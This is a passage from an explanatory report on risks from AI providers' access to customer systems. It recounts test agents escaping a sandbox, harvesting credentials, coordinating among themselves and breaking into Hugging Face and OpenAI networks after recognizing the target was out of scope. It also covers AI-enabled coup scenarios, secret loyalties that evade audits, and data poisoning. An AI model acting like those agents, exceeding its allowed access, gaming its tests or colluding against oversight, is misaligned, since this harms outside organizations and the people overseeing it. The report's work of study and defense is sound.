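The damage was smaller than this access would have allowed. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the agents' 17,600 actions failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, pointed out that whenever an agent sent a destructive command to the company's cloud service, it requested only a simulation. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. But the agents had read private data and copied some of it to public pages. The company had to rebuild servers and replace credentials.

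Early on July 12, most of the agents stopped running, and the investigators could not determine why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

### Two investigations of one break-in

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, said that AI agents had carried out the intrusion but that the company did not know which model they ran on. Its AI-based monitoring had detected the agents. When its staff tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own hardware. The attacking agents had been running without OpenAI's version of those safeguards.

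OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the intruders had reached its data. On July 19 a security alert led OpenAI to agents that had taken control of part of its research network. At first it saw no connection with Hugging Face. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company, and they warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with its break-in. It had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its part in the attack on July 21.

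OpenAI had missed several earlier chances to intervene. Agents left their first message in the software store on May 12, and later that month an internal team saw them using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, staff responding to another alert traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents' traffic crashed the store on July 4. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the board, and resumed testing on July 7. The agents had a new board the next day. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response in early July had not understood what the board was or why it mattered.

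### What the break-in adds about latent access

The example of the invented wholesaler covered credentials that a customer had given its provider, but Hugging Face had given these agents none. They started with credentials that some users had carelessly exposed, then searched each system they entered for keys to the next, much as the Drift thieves searched support records for passwords. On July 19, agents running on a different unreleased model found a key that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's software store and used it to regain administrator access. An agent that works in a firm's mailboxes and code will probably come across many more passwords than these agents found on the open internet, so its latent access is larger than its list of permissions suggests.

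The SVR seems to have needed many skilled people to exploit about 100 organizations through SolarWinds. In the Hugging Face break-in, 700 agents worked on one organization over a weekend without any human managers. They understood each other's messages even when these seemed too short to make sense, perhaps because most of the agents were copies of the same model working on similar tasks. A provider's agents at different customers are often copies of the same model too. Those agents would need somewhere to leave messages, and providers try to keep customers' work separate. But OpenAI had also tried to keep its test agents separate, and they still exchanged messages.

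OpenAI discovered the break-in about eight weeks after it first saw the message board. OpenAI could have read everything the agents wrote, including their reasoning. A customer usually sees much less of what an agent does, and would have more trouble noticing that several agents were working together.

The conditions were unusual, though, because OpenAI had asked the agents to hack something and had turned off safeguards. The episode did not affect OpenAI's customers' data. OpenAI later found that giving the model the instructions and software it has in ChatGPT could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. It also says its system for monitoring agents' reasoning, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. These are OpenAI's own estimates, made after the event, but it is plausible that ordinary customers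 are much safer, since they rarely give an agent an impossible hacking task. But a provider runs so many agents for customers that even very rare behavior could occur somewhere.

There is also no sign that any person or agent wanted lasting power over Hugging Face. The agents wanted to pass a test.

### The Medicare portal and Anthropic's October report

In June an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Portal, an Australian government site. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable." *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late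 disclosure, and lists three other government systems as potentially compromised. Some of the delay may have been the government's. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays and worries in Canberra.

Anthropic reported milder cases on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The report describes Claude using a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and getting around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than incidents it had reported earlier in the year.

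In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department that it might have information about a homicide and recalled seeing someone who matched the description, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). It left the fields for name and contact details blank. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. These cases are closer to everyday use than the attack on Hugging Face, because some of them happened while Anthropic was using Claude itself, not in tests.

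### Security mistakes or a warning about the models' aims

Much of what went wrong at OpenAI was ordinary carelessness. The company gave many test agents the same login to the software store, left its best monitoring off and restarted the tests before it understood what had happened. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it should have responded sooner to some early signals. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

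Anthropic's earlier incidents fit this explanation even better. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found that three models had compromised systems at three real organizations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) says that a misunderstanding with a testing partner, Irregular, had left the test environment connected to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* quotes Anthropic's later assessment that Claude "was told it was operating in a simulation without internet access." A model that attacks a real website after being told this has mistaken the site for part of the simulation, and the people who set up the test caused that mistake.

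Many of OpenAI's agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked whether the attack was ethical. One acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds but continued, writing, "However task impossible, peers doing it." Another stopped because of its doubts, but resumed after a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few agents refused to take part. The investigators found at most six that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Some of those saw no way to do so, which is partly a fault in the test's design.

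Poor isolation explains how the agents got out, but not why so many continued after recognizing that they should stop. OpenAI, which calls the incident a "warning shot," attributes their persistence partly to training. Attempts to cheat by probing the test environment became more common during one of the research model's training runs, and the training then rewarded them. OpenAI also found that some agents lost sight of their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access that might be useful to the group. They were still trying to do well on the test, but this behavior is the part of the episode most relevant to the argument that misaligned models might one day take over.

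The outside investigators could not determine how general these tendencies are. They had agreed with OpenAI not to cover how the behavior arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also could not run the research model. Because they had so much to read, they left most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. Platformer points out that no rule required OpenAI to publish this much.

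Better isolation would probably have stopped these agents, which had to escape a sandbox before they could reach another company's systems. It would do less to contain an agent that a firm has deliberately connected to its email, code and cloud accounts. That firm depends much more on the agent to stop when it recognizes that an action is outside its task.

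## The argument that a provider could use its access to seize power

In the cases so far, spies, thieves and test agents broke into other organizations' systems, and the US government fought with a provider over control of its models. Nobody used an AI provider's access to take over a country. Several researchers think an AI company could one day do so, but they mostly argue from how capable AI may become, and few argue directly from the access that customers grant. The argument from access is strong for spying and quiet sabotage but weak at present for a takeover, mainly because providers have the least access to the organizations that control armed force.

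### What the takeover scenarios claim

The most detailed account is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They think the likeliest people to attempt such a coup are leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials. They describe three ways in which advanced AI would help:

- Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. AI workers could replace them and obey a single person.
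- Models could have secret loyalties, which are undisclosed tendencies, deliberately put into a model, to advance a particular actor's interests.
- A few people could have exclusive use of the best AI for hacking, weapons design and political strategy.

Loyal AI workers and secretly loyal models are most dangerous once governments and armies have deployed them, while exclusive use could help plotters even without such deployment. The argument depends on AI that outperforms the best human experts in these fields. In April 2025, Forethought described such AI as far beyond the models of the time. Models have improved greatly since then, especially at hacking, but the scenarios also involve robots that can replace soldiers, and armies still consist mostly of people.

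Forethought also considers how secret loyalties might spread to other institutions. A chief executive could have the company's internal models make the next generation secretly loyal, and each generation could do the same to the next until loyal models reached the army. By the time the army tested them, the models might be very good at passing tests. Forethought adds that if one company's AI designed most military systems, those systems might share software, so a few flaws could make most of them vulnerable.

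The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes a fictional takeover of this kind. The head of an AI company fears that the government will push him aside, so he has an unmonitored model make the company's next models secretly loyal to him. As these models spread through the economy, the government and the military, they promote him and undermine his rivals until the president is a figurehead. The scenario requires one company to be well ahead of all the others. The team's guesses at the probability that a chief executive will use AI to become dictator range from 2 to 20 percent, assuming that AI itself does not take over.

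Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, worries more about dependence. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, an essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues that police forces and armies will need AI to defend against other people's AI. If one company's models get far enough ahead, only those models will be good enough for this defense, and Cotra warns that "we might be forced to rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude."

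*Twitter thread on AI takeover scenarios* (Ngo, 2024) describes a scenario in which nobody plans a takeover. Society already uses human-level AI for many tasks when a company trains a much better model. Humans lose control because the new model is misaligned, meaning it has aims its developers did not intend.

Two other pieces come closer to discussing the access that customers grant. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* warns that secretly loyal systems spread across the economy could constantly look for ways to serve their real masters. *What Happens When Frontier Models Write Most of the World's Code?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, recalls the problem of "trusting trust." In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson explained how a compiler, the program that turns source code into working software, could secretly add a backdoor to what it builds. The blogger points out that programmers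 now have to place the same kind of trust in a model outside their own systems.

### Five premises

To get from customers' systems to governing a country, a provider would need all of the following to be true:

1. It has access to a great many organizations, including some that affect who governs.
2. It can use that access in many places at about the same time.
3. It can do what it needs to do before anyone detects and stops it.
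4. It can turn control of computers into control of money, armed force or government.
5. It can keep what it has taken once people realize what happened.

Lesser abuses need fewer of these conditions. A provider that only wanted to spy on a competitor would need access to that company's systems and a way to avoid detection.

### Wide access, used all at once

Providers already have wide access to businesses' systems, but much narrower access to those of armed forces. Anthropic could not log in to the Pentagon's copy of Claude, and could change it only by supplying a new version for the Pentagon to test. Civilian agencies can be more exposed. The CDC, for example, was using the commercial version. Newspapers, political parties, banks and law firms can buy the same office agents as anyone else, and these organizations' email would be valuable to somebody trying to influence a government.

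A provider could use simple forms of access very quickly. Suppose it held 1.5 million credentials, the illustrative total for 1,000 firms like the wholesaler, and divided them among 10,000 agents. At one minute per credential, the agents would get through all of them in two and a half hours. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in one round of tests, so a large provider could probably spare the computing power. The outside services might limit how fast the agents could work, however.

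A minute is long enough to copy some recent email or delete some files, but not to learn how a firm works. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face took almost 13 hours to gain control of several groups of servers. Unlike those agents, a provider would not have to break in, but it would still need to work out what to do at each firm. The attacker who used Cline to install unwanted agents would likewise have had to give them something useful to do.

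### How long it could stay hidden

Intruders who only read data can go unnoticed for a long time. The SVR was inside its victims' networks for months, and the Drift thieves had access for more than a week. Victims of NotPetya and the Kaseya attack knew within hours that something was wrong, because their computers stopped working.

The risk of discovery also grows with the number of victims. The SolarWinds example used a 1 in 1,000 chance that each victim would discover the attack. At those odds, a provider that read the email of 20 firms would have a 98 percent chance of staying hidden, but one that read the email of 1,000 firms would have only a 37 percent chance. A provider might have better odds, because it keeps many of the records and its agents have ordinary reasons to open the same files.

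Anyone who wants to govern openly has to announce it eventually, and then has hours or days to win. The chief executive in the AI Futures scenario *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* avoids this by never announcing anything. The author explained in the comments that an earlier version had a military coup, which seemed unnecessary because an AI able to defeat the army with robots could probably take power by less heavy-handed means. Some readers doubted that subtle manipulation would be enough. The quiet version does assume an AI far better than people at persuasion and politics, which is a much bigger assumption than that an AI can read email.

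### From computers to money, force and government

Turning access to computers into lasting power is much harder than getting the access. In 2016 hackers inside the systems of Bangladesh's central bank sent 35 payment orders, worth nearly $1 billion, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The orders came through the proper network with valid credentials, but the New York bank blocked most of them, and the thieves got away with $81 million. Money in a bank account is usable only if other banks and the courts honor the record of it, so a provider that openly took a country's money could probably not spend much of it.

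Gaining control of armed force would be even harder. Armies do not run on office software, so access to every mailbox in a country would not give a provider control of its weapons. Even a company whose general-purpose model was secretly loyal to it might not control them. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson expects an automated army to have hundreds of specialized AI systems running different equipment. The company would have to build hidden control into all of these systems while military contractors checked the designs and security staff looked for foreign spies. Davidson thinks this might be impossible.

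But a coup may not need much of the army. Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, which argues that soldiers mostly want to end up on the winning side and avoid fighting one another. Plotters therefore seize radio stations to convince soldiers that the coup has already succeeded. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could be enough if the rest do not know what their colleagues think.

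This gives control of information more military value than the point about tanks suggests. In one Forethought scenario, most military personnel rely on the same AI adviser. A few officers staging a coup hack it and have it tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support. If an army depended on a provider's model for advice, the provider could attempt the same thing without having to hack it.

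The attempted coup in Turkey in July 2016 shows how easily a bid for power can fail. Plotters forced a presenter on state television to read a statement that they had taken power. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan then appeared on a private channel by video call and told people to go into the streets. The coup collapsed within a day, even though the plotters had tanks and aircraft. A provider would have to control or discredit nearly every channel its opponents could use, and it would have no troops of its own.

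A provider that tried to seize power would also have no claim to govern. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranks AI companies as a danger behind the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centers. He thinks AI companies mainly lack a state's "legitimacy and infrastructure," and that much of what they would need to do to seize power would be illegal or at least very suspicious. As Anthropic's chief executive, he has an interest in this conclusion, but he also warns, against that interest, that AI companies could use their products to "brainwash" the public.

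A head of state already has legitimacy and an army. Davidson told AXRP that a president can gather power openly and claim a legal reason for each step, while a company has to keep its preparations secret. A provider's access is therefore more dangerous if a government uses it than if the provider's own leaders do. A president could use it to learn which officials, judges and journalists were planning to resist. Amodei fears that governments will use AI to read a whole population's communications and stamp out disloyalty before it grows. A provider might help willingly, or because the government had threatened its business, as the Commerce Department was able to do in June 2026.

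Power could also concentrate without a coup. Qureshi describes an interview in which Hadshar argues that checks and balances evolved to work at human speed, and that people with vast AI workforces might get around them. Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* includes the case of a developer that sells its AI widely but keeps almost all of the economic benefit. This would be an enormous change, since no company earns even 1 percent of the world's GDP, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. A provider could become this powerful without misusing a customer's password, so better protection of credentials would not prevent it.

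### Keeping power afterwards

Customers could cut off much of a provider's access within days by revoking tokens, removing programs and blocking its internet addresses. The provider's models also run in large data centers that are easy to find, use a lot of electricity and often belong to cloud companies. In June the government made Anthropic disable two models with only a letter. A company trying to seize power would ignore a letter, but the police could go to the data centers.

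MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026) mentions a proposed AI Kill Switch Act, which would require covered developers to be able to shut down their systems. This could help a government stop misaligned models, but it would do less against a provider whose leaders were the threat, because those leaders would control the shutdown.

The power to revoke a provider's access is less useful if the consequences of using it would be too severe. If hospitals, payment companies and police forces could no longer work without a provider's agents, a government that shut the provider down would itself cause much of the damage it was trying to prevent. Code that the provider's models had written would also keep running after the shutdown. Cotra fears an extreme case, in which the army needs the company's AI to defend against the same company.

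Rulers also need people to keep working for them. Davidson mentions a coup in Ghana whose plotters eventually handed power back to a more democratic government because much of society would not cooperate with them. Sufficiently advanced AI could replace the uncooperative workers. Current models could replace some office staff, but not the people who drive trucks, repair power lines or guard buildings, so a provider that seized power now would soon need the cooperation of people with good reason to refuse.

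### Four ways to misuse the access

| Use | What it needs | Closest case so far | Plausible with current models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spying | Access to tokens, logs or the client program, and a few people who keep quiet | SolarWinds and Drift, both by outsiders | Yes |
| Selective sabotage | A way to treat chosen customers differently | None by a provider | Yes, on a small scale |
| Blackmail through threatened disruption | Customers who cannot manage without the provider, and protection from the police | Kaseya, by a criminal gang | Possible to attempt, but hard to get away with |
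| Takeover | All five premises | None | No |

Spying is the easiest way for a provider to use its access to gain power. It could read a competitor's plans, the notes of a regulator investigating it, or the draft of a law it disliked. A single insider with access to the right systems might be enough. The provider could profit from what it learned without revealing how it knew.

A provider could commit sabotage by having its model write slightly worse code for a competitor, or overlook a useful document when an opponent's lawyers searched their files. It could do this by adding a hidden instruction for one account, without training a new model. Agents make enough mistakes that a few deliberate ones would be hard to identify. But the instruction would be clear evidence of sabotage if an employee found it, so a careful provider would have to use it rarely.

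Blackmail is different because the victim has to know about it. The REvil gang could demand a ransom after the Kaseya attack because its members were hiding abroad. An AI provider has offices, shareholders and well-known executives, so prosecutors would know whom to arrest if it threatened to wipe its customers' files.

The argument is much more realistic if the provider stays within the law and threatens to leave a country. In February 2021, Facebook blocked news in Australia to protest a bill that would have made it pay publishers. It also blocked the pages of some health departments and emergency services. Facebook lifted the block about a week later, after the government agreed to amend the bill. If thousands of firms in a country relied on an AI provider's agents for daily work, the provider could put far more pressure on the government than Facebook did.

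### Would staff, rivals or customers stop it?

A provider's leaders would need some employees to help them and others not to notice. One engineer who went to a newspaper could end the attempt. Employees at AI companies can also put great pressure on management. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within a week. But they were supporting a chief executive against the board that was supposed to oversee him.

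AI could remove this check by replacing the employees. *Extreme power concentration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that soldiers could refuse orders and officials could delay them, while AI agents could be far more loyal. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, AI already does most of the company's research when the chief executive acts. He still needs a few permissions, and he gets them by telling compliant employees that he is secretly investigating insider threats, which lets them believe they are protecting the company.

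Models could also refuse to help with a coup, and Forethought wants them to alert independent parties when anyone asks. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, disagrees in Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). He thinks relying on a model's good character to prevent power grabs is "doomed to fail," because a model rarely knows enough about the outside world to recognize that it is taking part in one. He also thinks it would be undemocratic for companies to build models that decide for themselves when to leak secrets. He would rather give courts, legislators and the press strong AI to watch those in power. The Hugging Face break-in supports his doubts about relying on models, since the investigators found no agent that tried to warn a human.

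Competitors and governments would also respond. Cotra notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for years. If one of them attacked its customers, the others could help find and repair the damage. Barak expects AI to help cyber defenders more than attackers, because even a small charity could afford AI security staff that install fixes and watch its network around the clock. He adds that protecting many different systems may partly mean securing one AI layer that they share. This is reassuring if the attacker is an outsider, but a company that supplies the shared layer would control the defenses against its own attack.

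Cotra answers that a lead of a few months may not stay small. Once AI does most AI research, a company slightly ahead could improve its models so fast that its rivals' models would no longer be any defense. It could also keep its best model to itself. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on AI that companies use internally, discusses the privileged access that individuals or other AI systems inside a company may have to such systems. Outsiders may not know how capable these internal systems are.

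Cotra suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with a third party checking both. The sales requirement would narrow the gap between a company and everyone else, but it would also put the most dangerous hacking tools on the market. Forethought would share those tools first with only the people who protect critical systems. That seems safer, but someone would have to decide who qualifies.

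The risk of destroying the provider's business strongly deters executives who expect to run a profitable company for years. It is a weaker deterrent for a dishonest employee, who has much less to lose. It may also be weak for an executive who expects to lose the company anyway. The executive in the AI Futures scenario acts because he thinks the government is about to take control. The risk does not deter anyone who is confident that customers will never find out, so it protects customers better against blackmail than against spying.

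### If the models acted on their own

A takeover by misaligned models would not require anyone at the provider to agree to it, and the models' goals would not include the company's profits. But the provider's staff would share the customers' interest in finding the problem and could shut the models down, so the provider's monitoring would protect customers instead of helping to hide the attack.

The models' access would also be more scattered. OpenAI does not show its models the tokens it stores, so a model could not open the whole collection. Each copy could use only the permissions it had for its own task, unless it broke into something else. Copies at different firms would then need to coordinate, as the agents in OpenAI's tests did. But copies of the same model might make the same choice in similar situations without exchanging messages.

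Models could not hold office or own a company, so they would probably need people to act for them. The AI Futures Project points out that a chief executive who takes over with loyal AI looks the same from the outside as one whose AI is using him and will later turn on him, which ought to worry anyone considering such a plan. Davidson thinks people will be able to give models secret loyalties before models can scheme successfully on their own. A large team of AI researchers could design and test the deception in advance, whereas a scheming model would have to work it out alone and get it right the first time.

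Barak argues that current models show only "bounded misalignment." They may cheat at a task or break rules to finish it, but they do not pretend to do one task while pursuing an unrelated goal. He published this on July 13, 2026, eight days before OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in mostly fits his description, since the agents were trying to pass their test, but it casts some doubt on his hope that AI can reliably monitor AI. He expects a monitor with different instructions not to collude with the model it watches. But a monitor can be unreliable without colluding, as the investigators found when the models helping them adopted the agents' point of view.

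In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano raised another difficulty for takeover arguments that depend on wide access. He imagined AI spread broadly through society, but thought this less likely the faster AI improved. If progress is slow enough for AI to spread everywhere, competitors have time to keep up, but if one company suddenly leaps ahead, its best models may not have spread beyond its own offices. Standing access makes this less of an obstacle, because customers have already connected their systems to today's models. The company could release its new model under the old name, and the new model would have the access customers had granted to the old one.

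## Secret loyalties in deployed models

A provider that wants to misuse its access usually has to give an order. It might write a hidden instruction, send out an altered program or tell an employee to open the token store, and an investigator could later find evidence of any of these. A model with a secret loyalty would need no order at the time, because the tendency to serve somebody's interests would already be in its weights. Every customer would get the loyalty along with the model, and would itself have given the model access to its systems. The loyalty would also affect copies the provider cannot reach, such as the Pentagon's copy of Claude or one running on a customer's own hardware.

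A model could be secretly loyal to someone other than its provider. An employee or a foreign intelligence service that tampered with the model's training could exploit customers' systems without stealing any access tokens. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this to a leading model. But researchers have built simple secret loyalties into small models, and most of their audits failed to detect them.

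### Narrow and broad loyalties

In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) call the person or organization that benefits from a secret loyalty the principal. According to their summary of the paper, *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, the loyalty must be deliberate and hidden from the model's users and auditors. This excludes a misaligned model pursuing its own aims, as well as limits that a provider announces openly, like the two that Anthropic refused to drop for the Pentagon.

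Secret loyalties differ in how broadly they activate. One model might act on its loyalty only when it receives a particular password, while another might look for opportunities in every conversation. Loyalties also differ in how freely the model chooses its actions. It might always give the same fixed response, or it might do whatever it judges would help the principal most.

Suppose a competitor of the invented wholesaler had planted a secret loyalty to itself in the wholesaler's agent. If the loyalty were narrow, the agent might act on it only in bids to one hospital chain, by always quoting 3 percent too much. A manager who wondered why the wholesaler kept losing that chain's business could find the pattern by comparing the quotes with the price list. An agent with a broad loyalty would look for ways to help the competitor in all its work, but would act only when nobody seemed likely to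 check. It might leave a good customer's complaint unanswered one week and overlook a supplier's discount the next, and each incident would look like an ordinary mistake.

A broad loyalty requires a much more capable model than a narrow one, because the model has to work out what would help the competitor and who might notice. For a narrow loyalty, the model only has to recognize a name or a phrase. The competitor could trigger that loyalty from outside by emailing the wholesaler a document that contains the phrase.

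### Small models that passed their audits

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built what they describe as the first test models with narrow secret loyalties. They used three sizes of Qwen-2.5, a family of open-weight models. The largest has 32 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, while leading models have hundreds of billions or more. The test models were secretly loyal to a particular politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would help the politician, the model encouraged the user to act, even with violence or sabotage. Otherwise, it behaved like a normal assistant.

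At all three sizes, the loyalty appeared in about 70 percent of 200 conversations designed to trigger it. It appeared in at most 2.5 percent of similar conversations that lacked the trigger conditions, and in at most 1 percent of those in which a different politician stood to gain.

Lamerton and Roger then tried to expose the loyalty using five techniques, from asking about it directly to writing the start of a confession for the model to finish. They collected 30 replies for each technique and varied how much the auditor knew. Without the politician's name, the auditor never found the loyalty, even when told what activated it. With the name, the highest success rate was 17 percent, which came from questioning the middle-sized model directly. Petri, an automated auditing program, did no better unless it was told both the name and what activated the loyalty.

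The 17 percent means that 5 of 30 replies exposed the model, so an auditor who suspected the right politician and kept asking would soon have had something to investigate. But Lamerton and Roger also trained versions on the tampered examples mixed with a much larger amount of harmless material. No technique exposed these versions in more than 1 of 30 replies, although the loyalty still appeared in more than half of the conversations designed to trigger it.

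Checking the training data worked better. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 100 random examples from each set of training data by how worrying they looked. When an eighth of the data had been tampered with, five of the seven examples given the worst rating were tampered. When about 3 percent had been, one of the three examples given that rating was tampered. Finding one tampered example could start an investigation, but customers can't make this check because they don't have the training data.

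Poisoned data would also be harder to filter out of the enormous datasets behind leading models. In *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Banerjee and Aarne (2026) cite an Anthropic finding that 250 malicious documents were enough to put a simple backdoor into models of up to 13 billion parameters. A filter that caught 99.9 percent of such documents would therefore still fail against somebody who planted 250,000 of them, because 250 would get through. Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker could also disguise the data.

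### Do auditors need to see inside the model?

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing on a larger scale. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviors and not to admit it. One behavior was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator examined each version 16 times and ended each examination with ten guesses about what the model was hiding. Using ordinary chat, it guessed correctly in 35.5 percent of the examinations. The best extra tool, which had another model write many fragments of text for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58 percent. Success averaged only 22 percent for the versions hardest to audit, and none of the tools helped much with those.

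In AuditBench, tools that read the models' internal activity did worse than the best tools that used only the models' replies. This seems to contradict an earlier experiment, in which auditors found a planted goal only if they could examine the model's weights and training data. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, relies on that experiment to argue that most outside auditors have too little access. AuditBench doesn't really refute that argument, since its best tool needs the model to continue raw text outside the usual chat format, which most providers don't offer their customers.

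Other researchers have had more success with probes, small detectors trained on a model's internal activity. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested them on eight models that lied about hidden goals. Given a lie and an honest denial, the best type of probe scored the lie as more suspicious about 91 percent of the time in the median model. Guessing would achieve 50 percent, and the probes did only a little better than that on a model that hid its math ability.

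*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that how well such methods work depends heavily on how researchers trained the test model, even when the hidden behavior is equally strong. A real attacker could choose the kind of training that makes the behavior hardest to detect. But the investigator in AuditBench ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and today's best models would probably do better.

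### Grok 4 and other leading models

The closest public case in a leading model is Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Within two days, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes a test in which the computer scientist Simon Willison asked Grok to say in one word whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok first searched for Musk's posts on the subject. It did the same for questions about abortion and immigration, but not for one about the best type of mango.

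Grok's hidden instructions did not tell it to look for xAI's or Musk's views. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, xAI said the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own but, as xAI's product, should find out what the company or Musk thought. xAI changed the instructions to tell Grok to rely on its own analysis.

If xAI's explanation is right, Grok's searches for Musk's views were not evidence of a secret loyalty, because nobody intended the behavior. It was also easy to discover, since Grok displayed its searches. If the model had learned Musk's views in training and presented them as its own, there would have been no searches to notice.

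A security researcher who goes by Pliny the Liberator deliberately tampered with another widely used model, R1, from outside DeepSeek, the Chinese company that makes it. In 2025 the researcher put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek then used to train R1. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the text let users get around R1's safeguards. The backdoor did not favor any principal, but it shows that an outsider can influence a major model without breaking into the company that makes it.

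Researchers have shown narrow loyalties in small open models, and a backdoor and an apparently accidental bias in large ones. A broad loyalty in a leading model is still conjecture. Kwon and colleagues say it is an open question whether anyone could build one with current methods, and Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the judgment to scheme on somebody's behalf. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), Banerjee expects the danger to become serious within a few years, when AI can do AI research by itself and pass a loyalty on to its successors. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* puts the threshold for serious danger at about the same point.

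### Thompson's compiler

Readable source code does not always show whether a program is safe, as Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. An attacker could corrupt a compiler in three steps:

1. The attacker changes the compiler so that whenever it builds the Unix login program, it adds a password known only to the attacker. The login program's source code stays clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source code can see the change.
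2. The attacker makes the compiler recognize when it is building a new copy of itself, and add both changes to the copy.
3. The attacker builds this compiler once and then deletes both changes from its source code.

All the source code is now clean, but every compiler built with the corrupted one still adds the password. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." The SVR's attack on SolarWinds worked similarly.

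The lesson applies only partly to code that models write. Unlike Thompson's backdoor, a flaw written by a model appears in the source code, where a reviewer could find it. But the wholesaler's agent makes about 100,000 changes a year, so the firm would probably use a model to review most of them. If the reviewer were a copy of the model that wrote the code, it could have the same loyalty.

Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese intelligence tampering with a leading coding model in 2028. The model adds security flaws only to code that looks American, and no more often than an AI would normally make mistakes. When its developer finds out nine months later, companies and the government have to rewrite years of software because they cannot tell which parts are safe. The wholesaler would have about 75,000 suspect changes. The scenario probably overstates how hard recovery would be, because firms could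 have another company's model check the old code before discarding it.

Thompson's argument applies better to the models themselves. Nobody can read a model's weights like source code, and developers increasingly use one model to help build the next, much as programmers use an old compiler to build a new one. But a compiler copies its backdoor exactly, while training is unpredictable, so a loyalty might fade as the developer continued to train the model, or spread into behavior that people would notice. Banerjee gives the example of a model trained to favor North Korea that ends up praising authoritarian governments in general.

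David A. Wheeler, a computer scientist, showed that programmers can detect Thompson's attack by rebuilding the suspect compiler from its source code, starting with an unrelated compiler, and checking that the result is identical to the original. This works because a compiler, unlike model training, normally produces the same output from the same input. Banerjee and Aarne recommend research into repeatable training partly for this reason.

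### Records, approvals and cross-checks

Banerjee and Aarne want AI companies to keep tamper-proof records of their training data, of every change to it, and of the weights at each stage of training. If somebody later discovered a secret loyalty, investigators could work out when it first appeared and who had been working on the model. But complete records would take an enormous amount of storage, and Banerjee and Aarne say nobody has a practical way to keep them yet.

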